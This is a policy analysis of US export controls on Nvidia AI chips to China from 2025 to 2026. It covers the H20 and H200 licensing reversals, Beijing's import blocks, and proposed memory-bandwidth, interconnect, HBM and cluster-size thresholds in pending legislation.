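More than half of the memory bandwidth in China's AI chips comes from Nvidia's H20, which the company sold there freely until April 2025. The US government then stopped the sales, allowed them again, and later agreed to sales of the much stronger H200. Meanwhile, the Chinese government discouraged its companies from buying either chip. These reversals make it possible to compare the arguments for and against selling with what happened, although several things usually changed at once.

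### The H20 and the April 2025 licence requirement

Nvidia designed the H20 after BIS extended its export controls in October 2023 to the company's earlier China models, the A800 and H800. Tom's Hardware's *The tale of Nvidia's HGX H20* reports that Chinese cloud companies bought billions of dollars' worth of H20s. These companies already relied on Nvidia's CUDA software, and the H20 outperformed Chinese chips in practice. Somala cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia made more than a million H20s in 2024, most of which probably went to China.

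H20 orders jumped after DeepSeek released its models. By April 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million more for over $16 billion, according to IFP. IFP argued that the size of the order was a warning sign. A data centre could hold only about 2,700 H20s before it met BIS's definition of a supercomputer, so the buyers would have needed around 500 data centres to comply. Officials cited the supercomputer restrictions in a 9 April letter to Nvidia, which the company disclosed shortly after IFP published its argument.

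Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion. It eventually wrote down $4.5 billion, which covered finished chips and production it had committed to buy from TSMC. AMD wrote off $800 million for its equivalent chip, the MI308.

IFP put China's existing stock at roughly 1 million H20s, so delivering the whole order would have raised it to about 2.3 million. China ended up with about 1.5 million, so if these estimates are right, some 800,000 chips never arrived. Together they would have had 3.2 million TB/s of memory bandwidth, about 80% of what Huawei will add in 2026.

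### Washington relents and Beijing objects

In July 2025, after China agreed to a trade deal and eased exports of some rare earth metals, the Trump administration said it would license sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly argued that the chips would tie Chinese developers to Nvidia's CUDA software. Weeks later the administration arranged to take 15% of the companies' revenue from the sales. Jon Peddie, who runs a graphics-chip research firm, told Tom's Hardware that the payment showed that the national security issue was "a red herring", since a tax does not make a chip safer.

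Chinese companies had ordered around 700,000 H20s, worth between $8.4 billion and $9.8 billion, when China's internet regulator told the largest buyers to pause purchases while it investigated whether the chips contained American tracking features or backdoors. Nvidia denied that they did. The worry about tracking had some basis in American policy debates. IFP had recommended in April that BIS encourage chipmakers to build location checks into exported chips to catch smugglers, though such checks can also make the chips less acceptable to Beijing.

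By October, Chinese regulators had banned purchases of the H20 and another reduced-performance Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). IFP suggested that Beijing might be protecting Huawei, or holding out for the B30A, a chip with about half the performance of Nvidia's flagship B300. It expected the restrictions to end soon or be scaled back, because Huawei could not meet Chinese demand.

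### The H200 decision and the stock in Hong Kong

President Trump refused to release the B30A in November 2025, but in December he agreed to sales of the older H200 to approved Chinese customers. BIS moved the H200 to case-by-case review in January 2026. To collect a 25% tariff on the chips, the government required Nvidia to bring them from Taiwan, where TSMC makes them, into the United States before sending them to China.

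By May, Washington had cleared ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the American approvals were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips. But deliveries were still negligible in mid-July, according to Li (2026) in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*.

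Beijing loosened its restrictions slightly that summer. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported in August. But most of the licensed chips had to stay outside the mainland. They were to stay in Hong Kong, which could not power them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

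By early November about 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

Nvidia then stopped shipping licensed AI chips to China. Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before, amid allegations about his private conduct. His interim successor, Colette Kress, told analysts on 17 November that Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips in the quarter ending 25 October and had no current plans to sell more. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), she did not explain why. Plausible reasons include Beijing's import restrictions, BIS's new rule on data centres and closer scrutiny of Nvidia's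 compliance.

The sales figure does not fit easily with the reported stockpile. If Nvidia had sold all 600,000 chips that quarter for $2.4 billion, each would have cost only $4,000, about a third of the price of the much weaker H20. At any price above the H20's $12,000, $2.4 billion buys fewer than 200,000 chips. Either the sources overestimated the stock, or Nvidia had not yet counted most of it as sold.

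### Which government set the volumes

| Period | American policy | Chinese policy | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 to early April 2025 | H20 needs no licence | No general block on H20 purchases | About 1.5 million H20s sold |
| April to July 2025 | H20 needs a licence | No general block | Nvidia stops sales and writes down $4.5 billion |
| August to December 2025 | Government offers H20 licences for 15% of revenue | Regulators first pause, then ban purchases | Orders for 700,000 H20s in doubt |
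| January to July 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Regulators withhold most import approvals | Negligible deliveries |
| August to mid-November 2026 | Same policy, with ten approved buyers | Regulators let in small batches | About 10,000 H200s each for several companies |
| From 17 November 2026 | H200 still open to case-by-case review | Large imports still blocked | Nvidia no longer ships |

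American policy was the main limit on chip sales to China until July 2025. After that, Chinese policy was usually the tighter limit. Prices that Reuters reported in November support this reading. A server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan, roughly $900,000, in mainland China at the end of October, about three times its price a year earlier. Buyers would be unlikely to pay so much if they could collect licensed chips from Hong Kong.

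The two policies were not independent. Beijing imposed its pause a few months after Washington showed that it could cut off the H20 without notice, and that may have made Chinese officials more wary of American chips. American conditions, including the tariff and a cap on each product's exports, also made the H200 less attractive. Washington's permission alone did not produce large sales.

Chinese buyers also turned to chips that met the American limits. In October Reuters reported orders from Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba for over 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia graphics card, at a total list price above $35 billion. That is more than twice the value of the H20 order that alarmed IFP. If each card stays under the 1,400 GB/s memory bandwidth limit in Intel's 2025 letter, 3 million would have at most 4.2 million TB/s, about 70% as much as all the H20s in China. Beijing banned the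 RTX Pro 6000D a year earlier, and nobody has reported how many 5500s it will let in.

### The reported LPU for China

In August 2026 The Information reported that Nvidia would ship small batches of its Groq-based LPU to Chinese customers by the end of the year. It cited two Nvidia employees, who said several customers had already placed orders. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies report it will ship Groq-based LPUs to China by year-end* describes the reported chip as using the same silicon as the ordinary Groq 3 LPU. Nvidia had supposedly rewritten the software that divides work between LPUs and GPUs so that the LPU could run beside processors available in China instead of the Rubin GPUs it was designed for.

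Nvidia called the report incorrect. In August, a spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the company had no LPU sales in China and "no China-specific LPU product in our roadmap". Tom's Hardware points out that this was narrower than Huang's denial in March, when he called a similar report "totally false". Read literally, the August statement doesn't rule out selling the ordinary LPU, the chip The Information described, in China later, but it doesn't prove that Nvidia plans to do so.

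The LPU's TPP is twice the threshold for the upper band of 3A090, so Nvidia would need a licence to send one to China. This casts doubt on the employees' reported claim that the chip already complied with American export rules. They may have meant that it stays under the ceilings for case-by-case review.

Making LPUs for China would not take TSMC capacity or scarce memory from American customers' GPUs, as making new H20s would. But LPUs need to be paired with chips that have plenty of memory, and China already has 1.5 million H20s. If the software worked as described, LPUs could make those older chips more useful by handling the parts of decode that need the most bandwidth.

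### The case for refusing

Somala and IFP made the case against selling the H20 in spring 2025, and IFP applied it to stronger chips later that year. They argue that inference makes a country's AI more capable, that China doesn't have enough hardware for it, and that American chips would fill a gap that Chinese factories can't. They also have to show that the security gained is worth more than the sales lost.

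The link between inference and capability is the best supported of these claims. But judging by the calculations with 1,000 H20s, a well-funded government can find the hardware for a few demanding projects under almost any limit. Refusing to sell a million chips mainly reduces how many agents a country can run, practice answers it can generate and users it can serve at once.

It is less certain whether China is short of inference hardware. The tripled price of H200 servers and the huge orders for weaker cards suggest scarcity, although traders also charge more for restricted chips because selling them is risky. IFP cites DeepSeek's chief executive, who said the company's problem was bans on advanced chips, not money. But Somala also describes a large stock of idle chips left over from 2023, when many Chinese companies bought hardware for models they later abandoned. Those chips would still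 be useful for inference.

Somala also argues that efficient Chinese software could outweigh a hardware deficit. If the United States had 15 times as much hardware but China needed only a thirtieth as much for each answer, China could run twice as much inference. He bases this on DeepSeek's R1, whose inference he says cost about 27 times less than that of OpenAI's o1. That figure seems to compare prices, since Rhodium Group found that DeepSeek charged about 4% as much as OpenAI for access, and OpenAI's price may have included a large profit. Rhodium also expected other companies to adopt DeepSeek's published methods, so the advantage was unlikely to last. The argument is also in tension with the case for a ban, because a country that can do so much with old chips loses less when it can't buy new ones.

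In July 2026 The Information reported that Chinese officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, to train models, but wanted them to give Chinese processors priority for inference. Beijing evidently thinks it can do without American chips more easily for inference than for training. This weakens the argument for singling out inference hardware, though Beijing may also want to guarantee Huawei customers in the market where its chips are most competitive.

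Whether American chips would add to Chinese supply depends as much on how many comparable chips China can get elsewhere as on how good they are. IFP cited the legal test for "foreign availability", which treats a control as ineffective if buyers can get comparable goods elsewhere in sufficient quantities. By that test, China clearly could not replace the H20 in April 2025. Huawei's best chip was slower at inference, and IFP thought Huawei might have enough parts for only about a million more.

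By late 2026 Huawei's 950DT has better specifications than the H20, with the same memory bandwidth and more than three times the arithmetic speed, but China still can't make enough of these chips. Huawei will produce about 320,000 950DTs this year, and all its 2026 chips together have the bandwidth of fewer than a million H20s. American sales on the scale of the 2025 order would therefore still add a lot of bandwidth.

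IFP's larger estimates assume sales that never happened. In December 2025, IFP calculated that the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new compute as China in 2026 if there were no exports or smuggling. Unrestricted H200 sales would cut that lead to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. IFP expected Chinese companies to buy in volume because Beijing had not restricted the H200. The companies wanted the chips, but Beijing blocked most of the purchases. Even the 600,000 chips reportedly in Hong Kong equal only 2.6% of the computing power that Nvidia will ship this year.

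Those 600,000 chips would matter a good deal to China, however. If all reached the mainland, they would add about 68% as much arithmetic capacity and 75% as much memory bandwidth as Huawei's 2026 output. The chips known to have arrived would add much less. If all ten approved buyers had received 10,000 each, those chips would add about an eighth as much bandwidth as Huawei's 2026 output.

Much of the benefit of a ban on selling chips to China depends on preventing smuggling. In IFP's October 2025 model, the United States would get 31 times as much new compute as China under a perfectly enforced ban, but only 11 to 12 times as much if smugglers took 4% of American chips. That is still well above the lead of less than 4 times that IFP expected if Nvidia could sell the B30A, so on these assumptions a ban with some smuggling is better than open sales.

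IFP argued that refusing to sell H20s to China would free production slots for American customers' chips, because Nvidia could sell every chip it made and was limited by factory capacity. The $4.5 billion write-down shows that this substitution does not work for chips Nvidia has already built for China. Tom's Hardware also thought that Nvidia probably had enough defective dies from its better chips to make more H20s, which would use silicon that American buyers did not want. Those H20s would still need memory and packaging, so they would still compete with American orders, but less. A ban that gives manufacturers several months' warning would avoid most of the write-down, but would also give buyers time to stockpile.

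### The case for selling

Supporters of sales argue that Chinese customers help pay for the research that keeps American chipmakers ahead. They also argue that sales keep Chinese developers on American software and take customers from Huawei. They add that most Chinese inference is for ordinary business, so refusing to sell chips for it does little for security.

Most supporters of selling these chips to China don't argue for unlimited sales. According to IFP, a White House adviser said in October 2025 that the administration would approve only less advanced chips, in quantities that preserved the American lead. Huang went further, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports.

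China provided about 26% of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls, by IFP's estimate, and the 2025 H20 order alone was worth $16 billion. But this revenue adds to research funding only if Nvidia would not have earned it elsewhere. While factories can't meet demand, a lost Chinese sale mostly means that another buyer gets the chip sooner. The argument that Chinese sales fund research would be much stronger in a slump, when Nvidia had spare capacity and its rivals in China did not face the same limits. It is also stronger for companies with weaker demand, and AMD's $800 million loss fell on a much smaller chip business than Nvidia's.

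Chinese cloud companies chose the H20 partly because they depend on CUDA, and years of code written for Nvidia chips make switching expensive. Lutnick argues that Washington gains influence if this dependence continues. But dependence gives Washington leverage only if it might cut off supply, and each cut-off encourages customers to leave. Chinese regulators cited possible American control over the chips when they paused H20 purchases. Peddie told Tom's Hardware that nobody would buy American chips if they thought Washington might shut them down, and he considered a remote shutdown commercially suicidal for that reason.

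Software also ties buyers to Nvidia less firmly in inference than in training. A company that serves one popular model can have engineers adapt that model to a new chip and then run it for months. A training team changes its code constantly and needs thousands of chips to work together reliably. DeepSeek's experience fits this, since it gave up on training its R2 model on Huawei's chips but now uses them to serve some users. Selling inference chips is therefore a weak way to preserve American influence. Selling the H200, which Beijing wants for training, may preserve more, but policymakers face a trade-off because the chips that create the most dependence also add the most capability.

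One argument for the sales is that the chips are for civilian use, since the buyers are mostly consumer internet companies. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that the H20 was "not a military product" and that banning it would bring "zero national security benefit". It also said that China had ample domestic chips, which is hard to reconcile with orders for 700,000 H20s from companies that could have bought Chinese ones.

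Most tokens that Chinese chips produce probably go to chatbots, advertising, translation and programming. BIS accepts part of this argument, since its November 2026 rule exempts commercial recommender systems. But civilian companies also develop models that a military could use, and Tencent's work with H20s shows that a chip sold for inference can end up training a model. A ban on a million chips won't stop a military project that needs a few thousand, so military use alone is a poor reason for a broad ban. The broader case is for slowing Chinese AI as a whole, and anyone who accepts that aim has to accept that civilians will bear most of the burden.

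### Did the refusals help Huawei?

Supporters of sales say that each American chip sold in China takes a sale from Huawei. With fewer customers, Huawei would have less money for new designs and fewer engineers improving its software. IFP answers that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand anyway, and that Beijing will reserve customers for it whatever Washington does.

Huawei grew quickly after legal H20 sales stopped, and analysts who thought it could barely grow were wrong. Its output is on course to nearly double in 2026. In October 2025, IFP collected forecasts of Huawei's 2026 output that ranged from 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, counting about five of Huawei's 910C chips as one B300. Epoch AI's estimate of actual 2026 output comes to roughly 220,000 on the same basis.

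This growth is not good evidence that the refusals caused it. Memory supply has limited Huawei's production, and half of its 2026 chips are 950PRs, which avoid the shortage by using slower memory. While Huawei can sell everything it makes, gaining or losing potential customers does not change its output. Extra demand would lead to longer waiting lists, higher prices or customers paying in advance. Public estimates cover Huawei's production but not these effects, so they don't show whether sales or refusals changed demand for its chips.

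Overlapping events also make it impossible to isolate the effect of the American licence requirement on Huawei. Washington allowed sales of the H20 again in July 2025, and Beijing began to block it within weeks. An American export ban and a Chinese import ban have much the same effect on Huawei, and both came into play that year. Smugglers were also bringing in competing chips. By Epoch AI's median estimate, the computing power smuggled by the end of 2025 equals three-quarters of Huawei's 2026 output. In the same period, reasoning models increased demand for chips of every kind.

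Chinese commentators nonetheless blame Washington for the shift to domestic chips. The state-run Global Times reported experts' view that American pressure could speed up the shift in *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026). The newspaper has an obvious interest in discouraging controls, and Beijing was pursuing self-sufficiency in chips before the H20 existed. Rhodium Group wrote in early 2025 that American policymakers had already accepted faster Chinese self-reliance as a drawback of the controls. They were betting that Chinese factories could not make enough chips to meet the extra demand.

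That bet depends heavily on factory equipment. IFP estimated that the United States and its partners had 35 to 38 times China's capacity for advanced processor wafers in 2025. It put their effective advantage at 170 to 180 times, assuming that 60% of their chips worked, compared with 12.5% of China's. Rhodium cites a Financial Times report that SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, had already raised its share of working chips from 20% to 40%. At 40%, IFP's method gives an advantage of about 55 times.

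Rhodium blames part of SMIC's improvement on Dutch and Japanese toolmakers, which could still service machines in Chinese factories after American companies had to withdraw their engineers. The toolmakers replied that Chinese engineers would quickly replace them if they left. IFP wants to go further and bar all exports of the immersion lithography machines that China uses to print advanced chips. Such a ban would limit Huawei's output whether or not Nvidia sold chips in China, so the argument about Huawei's lost customers would matter much less.

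## Ways to redraw the thresholds

Congress may soon write a memory-bandwidth limit for AI chips into law. On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. He had not signalled support for them before, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the bills needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so anything in the final text is very likely to become law. Negotiators had not released that text by 4 December, so the figures below come from earlier versions.

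### The bills in Congress

The AI OVERWATCH Act would change the chip thresholds most. Representative Brian Mast introduced the House version (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) in December 2025, and Senator Jim Banks introduced the Senate version (U.S. Senate, 2026) in April 2026 with co-sponsors from both parties. Both would require a licence to send China any chip that 3A090 already lists, or any data-centre chip that reaches at least one of the limits in Intel's 2025 letter: 1,400 GB/s of total DRAM bandwidth, 1,100 GB/s of interconnect bandwidth, or 1,700 GB/s for the two combined.

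The bill would therefore turn a private instruction to a few companies into a published rule that a later administration could not quietly drop. BIS would have to send Congress each proposed licence 30 days in advance and certify that the sale would not reduce American buyers' supply of chips or HBM. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that American companies should not have to queue behind Chinese ones.

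The Senate version also defines "restricted" chips, for which BIS must refuse every licence. A chip is restricted if it has a TPP of 21,000 or more, or a TPP of 1,600 with a performance density of 21. A chip that first went on sale after 1 January 2026 is restricted at much lower levels, including any TPP of 4,800 or more. Memory bandwidth is not a criterion for this category.

The bill would restrict the Groq 3 LPU because it is new and has a TPP of 9,600, although it stays under both of BIS's current ceilings for case-by-case review. BIS could still license the H200. It could also license a new version of the H20 with the memory of a Rubin GPU, because that chip's TPP of 2,368 would fall just below the lowest relevant limit. The bill would thus ban some inference chips for their arithmetic speed while allowing BIS to license a chip with nearly five times the H20's memory bandwidth.

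The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Mast offered in June, set no end date for these refusals. The version that Banks got into the Senate defence bill in July would last 18 months, according to *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office. Faisal's account of the December agreement also gives 18 months.

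Four other bills would change who gets chips, or how Washington keeps track of them:

- The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. The Senate included it in a defence bill that passed 77–20 in October 2025, as Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reports. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reports that lawmakers left it out of the final version that December. Banks's office says that its main principles went into BIS's January 2026 rule on the H200.
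- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips. It is in the December package.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, and would give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. It is also in the package.
- The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote use of listed chips as well as shipments. The House passed it in January 2026. The December package does not include it as a separate bill, but Faisal says that the AI OVERWATCH measure now contains language on remote access.

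### A memory-bandwidth limit

IFP proposed two ways to control inference chips in April 2025. BIS could cover any data-centre AI chip packaged with HBM that would itself need a licence if sold separately, or it could add memory bandwidth to 3A090 as a third measure alongside TPP and density. The first would reuse existing definitions, while the second would be easier to adjust, and IFP did not prefer either outright. AI OVERWATCH takes the second approach.

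Either would cover the H20, which has HBM3 and nearly three times the bandwidth of the 1,400 GB/s limit. A bandwidth limit also covers some products it wasn't meant to control. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card has 1,792 GB/s, and Intel's Xeon Max, a server processor for scientific computing, has about 1,600 GB/s from its 64 GB of HBM2E. Both versions of the bill exempt chips not designed or marketed for data centres, which excludes the gaming card. The House version would have covered the Xeon Max, but the Senate version adds an exemption for ordinary processors.

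The data-centre exemption is a weak test because it depends on the seller's marketing. A buyer can put eight gaming cards in a server, and they decode as fast as their memory allows, however they were marketed. The exemption would make little difference for the RTX 5090, because its TPP of about 6,700 already puts it in 3A090. It matters more for a card with fast memory and a TPP below 4,800.

Nvidia has already designed around the 1,400 GB/s bandwidth limit. Reuters reported in 2025 that its RTX Pro 6000D, a card for the Chinese market, had 1,398 GB/s. Three of these cards together have slightly more bandwidth than one H20. BIS could lower the limit to 1,000 GB/s, but that would cover the RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022 with 1,008 GB/s, unless the marketing exemption applied.

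IFP's HBM option would not cover the RTX Pro 6000D, because the card uses GDDR memory. Huawei's 950PR reaches 1.6 TB/s with memory that probably isn't HBM. The HBM test works best against chips with several terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, which are hard to build without HBM.

### Counting SRAM

Neither IFP's options nor the bill counts SRAM. If a 1,400 GB/s limit included SRAM bandwidth, the LPU would exceed it more than a hundredfold. Much ordinary hardware would also exceed the limit, because every modern processor keeps recently used data in small SRAM caches. A 64-core server processor that reads 128 bytes per core on each cycle at 4 GHz moves about 33 TB/s from its fastest cache.

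BIS could count SRAM only on chips with at least, say, 250 MB of it. An H100 has far less than that in its main shared cache, and an LPU has 500 MB. But AMD's EPYC 9684X server processor has 1,152 MB of shared cache, so the rule would still need an exemption for ordinary processors. A designer could evade the threshold by putting 240 MB on each chip and using twice as many chips. That would be easier than splitting a GPU, since an LPU system already spreads one model over hundreds of chips.

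The LPU's TPP already puts it in 3A090, so counting SRAM would have only two effects. It would push the LPU above the 6,500 GB/s ceiling for case-by-case review, which could matter soon if the final defence bill drops the ban on new chips. It would also bring a future SRAM chip with a TPP just under 2,400 under the controls, though no company is known to have planned one.

### Memory capacity and the 1,280 GB cluster limit

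The most developed proposal based on memory capacity applies to clusters and is meant to catch secret training. In 2025, Scher and colleagues proposed an international agreement that would ban pre-training above 10²⁴ operations and require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, tested whether a developer could evade the agreement by spreading the work over many unregistered sites.

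In the method Rahman modelled, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps. The sites then exchange compressed corrections over an ordinary 100-megabit internet connection. A developer could use this method to reach 10²⁵ operations with 34 sites, each within the 16-H100 limit, and about $31 million of hardware. Reaching 10²⁶ would take 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion.

Each site must hold a copy of the model, so the site's memory limits the model's size. A cluster of 50 older A100 chips does about as much arithmetic as 16 H100s but has 4,000 GB of HBM, while the H100s have 1,280 GB. Rahman therefore recommends that owners register any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either arithmetic or memory, which adds a limit of 1,280 GB of HBM. According to the simulation, the largest model that fits on an unregistered site would fall from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion.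 A developer would need roughly five times as many sites for a model of equal quality, and training with 10²⁵ operations would cost about 50% more.

An extra $15 million would not deter a government, and Rahman claims only that more sites mean more purchases and more staff who might talk. The numbers are uncertain because Rahman fitted the simulator to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 sites, while the largest published run of this kind used 72.7 billion parameters.

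A memory limit would affect inference because inference chips have to hold the model in memory, plus a KV cache for every user. If the threshold counted only arithmetic performance and was set at the equivalent of 16 H100s, an owner could run about 107 H20s without registering. Those H20s would have 428 TB/s of memory bandwidth, eight times as much as 16 H100s. Adding the 1,280 GB memory limit would cut that to 13 H20s with 52 TB/s, almost the same as the 16 H100s. A company would then have to register its fourteenth H20, even if it had never trained a model.

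Rahman expects little burden on ordinary users, since an eight-GPU H100 server has only 640 GB. For newer chips the memory limit would rarely add anything, because two Rubin GPUs already exceed 16 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic. (One sentence in the study puts the trigger at 4,000 GB instead, which contradicts the rest of the proposal and would let a cluster of 49 A100s through.)

The limit would not stop anyone from running large models. A site with 1,280 GB can hold DeepSeek-R1 at 8-bit precision and about 600 GB of caches. Separate inference sites don't need to communicate, so an operator could run hundreds of them, and the limit would restrict inference only if inspectors treated sites with a common owner as one cluster. The limit would also miss memory that isn't HBM. By arithmetic alone, 31 of Huawei's 950PRs would stay under the registration limit with nearly 4,000 GB between them.

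None of the bills limits the memory of a single chip. A limit of 80 GB, the H100's capacity, would cover the H20 and miss the LPU. It would also cover workstation cards with 96 GB and Apple's M3 Ultra desktop chip, which launched with up to 512 GB. Limiting capacity multiplied by bandwidth would not help either. The M3 Ultra scores higher than the H20 because it has more than five times the memory at about a fifth of the bandwidth, and the LPU scores far lower than both.

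### A link-speed limit

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if its links to other chips reached 600 GB/s, a condition BIS later dropped. AI OVERWATCH would bring back link speed as a separate trigger, set at 1,100 GB/s. This would cover the LPU and the Rubin GPU but not the H100, H200 or H20, which all have 900 GB/s.

Returning to the 600 GB/s link limit would cover all five. Nvidia responded to that limit before by selling the A800 and H800, which had slower links. An H20 with slower links would be worse at serving large mixture-of-experts models, which send tokens between chips at every layer, but it would run a small model that fits on one chip just as fast.

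The bill does not define interconnect bandwidth or total DRAM bandwidth. BIS defined DRAM bandwidth in its January 2026 rule and would probably reuse that definition. Interconnect bandwidth could count traffic in one direction or both, although the LPU's 2.5 TB/s would exceed the limit even if halved. Without a definition, the interconnect limit could also cover network switches, the chips that route traffic between servers. Broadcom's Tomahawk 5 switch handles 6,400 GB/s and is used in data centres, so neither exemption clearly protects it. Its coverage would depend on whether its small built-in processors count as the "digital processing units" that the bill requires.

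### Tighter controls on HBM

Another approach is to restrict the memory that China needs for its own chips. Grunewald and Akula (2026), in *High-Bandwidth Memory*, identify several gaps in the December 2024 controls:

- **Notice:** Chinese companies had nine months of signals that the controls were coming, and another month between their announcement and their start. The HBM they stockpiled in that time was enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips.
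- **Extraction:** Several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors, so that buyers in China could take it off again. SemiAnalysis thinks this has stopped.
- **Tools:** The controls leave out equipment for hybrid bonding, a way of joining the layers of a stack that future HBM will probably need. Japanese and Dutch companies can still sell China some older lithography machines.
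- **CXMT:** China's main memory maker is not on BIS's Entity List, partly because Japan lobbied for a toolmaker that earns 45% of its revenue in China.

Grunewald and Akula want BIS to list CXMT, control bonding tools, give much less notice and warn packaging companies about HBM that buyers could easily remove. They also want to ban servicing of Dutch lithography machines in China. The MATCH Act goes less far because, according to Faisal, negotiators replaced a ban on servicing restricted machines with a requirement for American permission.

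These measures would act slowly, because CXMT has probably bought enough equipment to last through 2026 or 2027. They also wouldn't affect finished American chips or the 950PRs that supply nearly a third of the bandwidth Huawei is adding this year. But they would restrict Chinese production without reducing Nvidia's sales, so they are compatible with almost any view about selling the H20.

### Caps on total quantity

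A limit on total quantity deals with the problem of many small chips, but it requires choosing a unit. BIS's November 2026 rule for data centres uses a total TPP of 12,000,000. About 758 H100s reach that limit, and together they have 2,540 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 60.6 TB of memory. The table shows how many of each chip would reach the same limit, and how many would match those 758 H100s in memory bandwidth or capacity.

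| Chip | Reach 12,000,000 TPP | Reach 2,540 TB/s | Reach 60.6 TB of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 758 | 758 | 758 |
| H200 | 758 | 529 | 430 |
| H20 | 5,068 | 635 | 632 |
| Rubin GPU | 86 | 132 | 211 |
| Groq 3 LPU | 1,250 | 17, if SRAM counts | 121,000 |

Adding a bandwidth cap would close most of the gap for GPUs. It would cut the number of H20s allowed by seven-eighths and would not affect Rubin, which reaches the TPP limit first. It would be simple to run, since data centre operators already know which chips they have.

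Bandwidth is a poor measure of the LPU's inference capacity. The 1,250 LPUs that reach the TPP limit have 187,500 TB/s of bandwidth, 74 times as much as the H100s, but only 625 GB of memory, which is too little for DeepSeek-R1 (about 670 GB at 8-bit precision). With the dense 70-billion-parameter model, they have room for about 420 answers of 8,192 tokens at once, compared with about 41,000 on the H100s. If each answer ran at the 3,431 tokens a second that Nvidia reported for a smaller model, the LPUs would generate about 1.4 million tokens a second, while the H100s could generate up to 1.6 million at the batch size of 256 used earlier.

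So 74 times the bandwidth would produce no more text, although each user would get it much faster. A bandwidth cap that counted SRAM would allow only 17 LPUs, which have 8.5 GB between them and could run almost nothing. A cap on DRAM bandwidth alone would not cover the LPU. The TPP limit happens to treat 1,250 LPUs and 758 H100s as equal, which is about right for this model. It would not be right if the customer paired the LPUs with chips that have plenty of memory, such as H20s, which may not count towards the limit.

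BIS's January rule caps shipments of each product at half of its American sales, which avoids the need to choose a unit. For any one chip, half of the total TPP sold is also half of the total bandwidth and memory. But the cap rises with every sale in the United States, so a chip that sells well there gets a large allowance.

AI OVERWATCH contains a looser quantity test, which would require officials to certify that a sale does not harm the American advantage in total installed "processing power capacity". China is much closer to the United States in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic, so a certificate based on arithmetic would understate how much a shipment of H20s matters for inference.

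### Rules on use and remote access

Rules on use can distinguish between customers who buy the same chip. IFP relied on one such rule, the supercomputer restriction, when it argued against the 2025 H20 order. These rules need no new chip threshold, but enforcing them requires finding out what happens inside a Chinese data centre, where a few thousand H20s running inference look much like a few thousand generating practice answers for training.

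Remote-access rules are easier to enforce because the cloud company is usually outside China and keeps billing records. For now they apply only to listed chips, so they don't cover any chip that 3A090 leaves out. If AI OVERWATCH's bandwidth limit became law, BIS could also apply it to rented chips, which would bring H20s in a Malaysian data centre under the rules.

Location checks would support both kinds of rule. IFP describes a method in which a server sends a chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay puts an upper limit on how far away the chip can be. IFP cites an estimate that such a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. IFP would reward chipmakers that include the feature by applying tighter controls in smuggling hotspots to chips without it. Rahman points out that the feature cannot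 be added to many chips already in use. Nvidia took a step in this direction on 30 November, when it announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States must run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits.

### Leaving the thresholds alone or loosening them

Critics of tighter controls, such as ITIF, mostly argue for broader access to China rather than for a particular threshold. The loosest thresholds in force are BIS's ceilings for case-by-case review, a TPP of 21,000 and a bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s. Banks says AI OVERWATCH would make that policy permanent law, but the bill's ban on new chips is much stricter than BIS's policy on them.

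If 3A090 stayed unchanged, the H20 would still need a licence because of the April 2025 letter. But that requirement would remain easy to reverse, since officials imposed it and then relaxed it within months without changing a published threshold.

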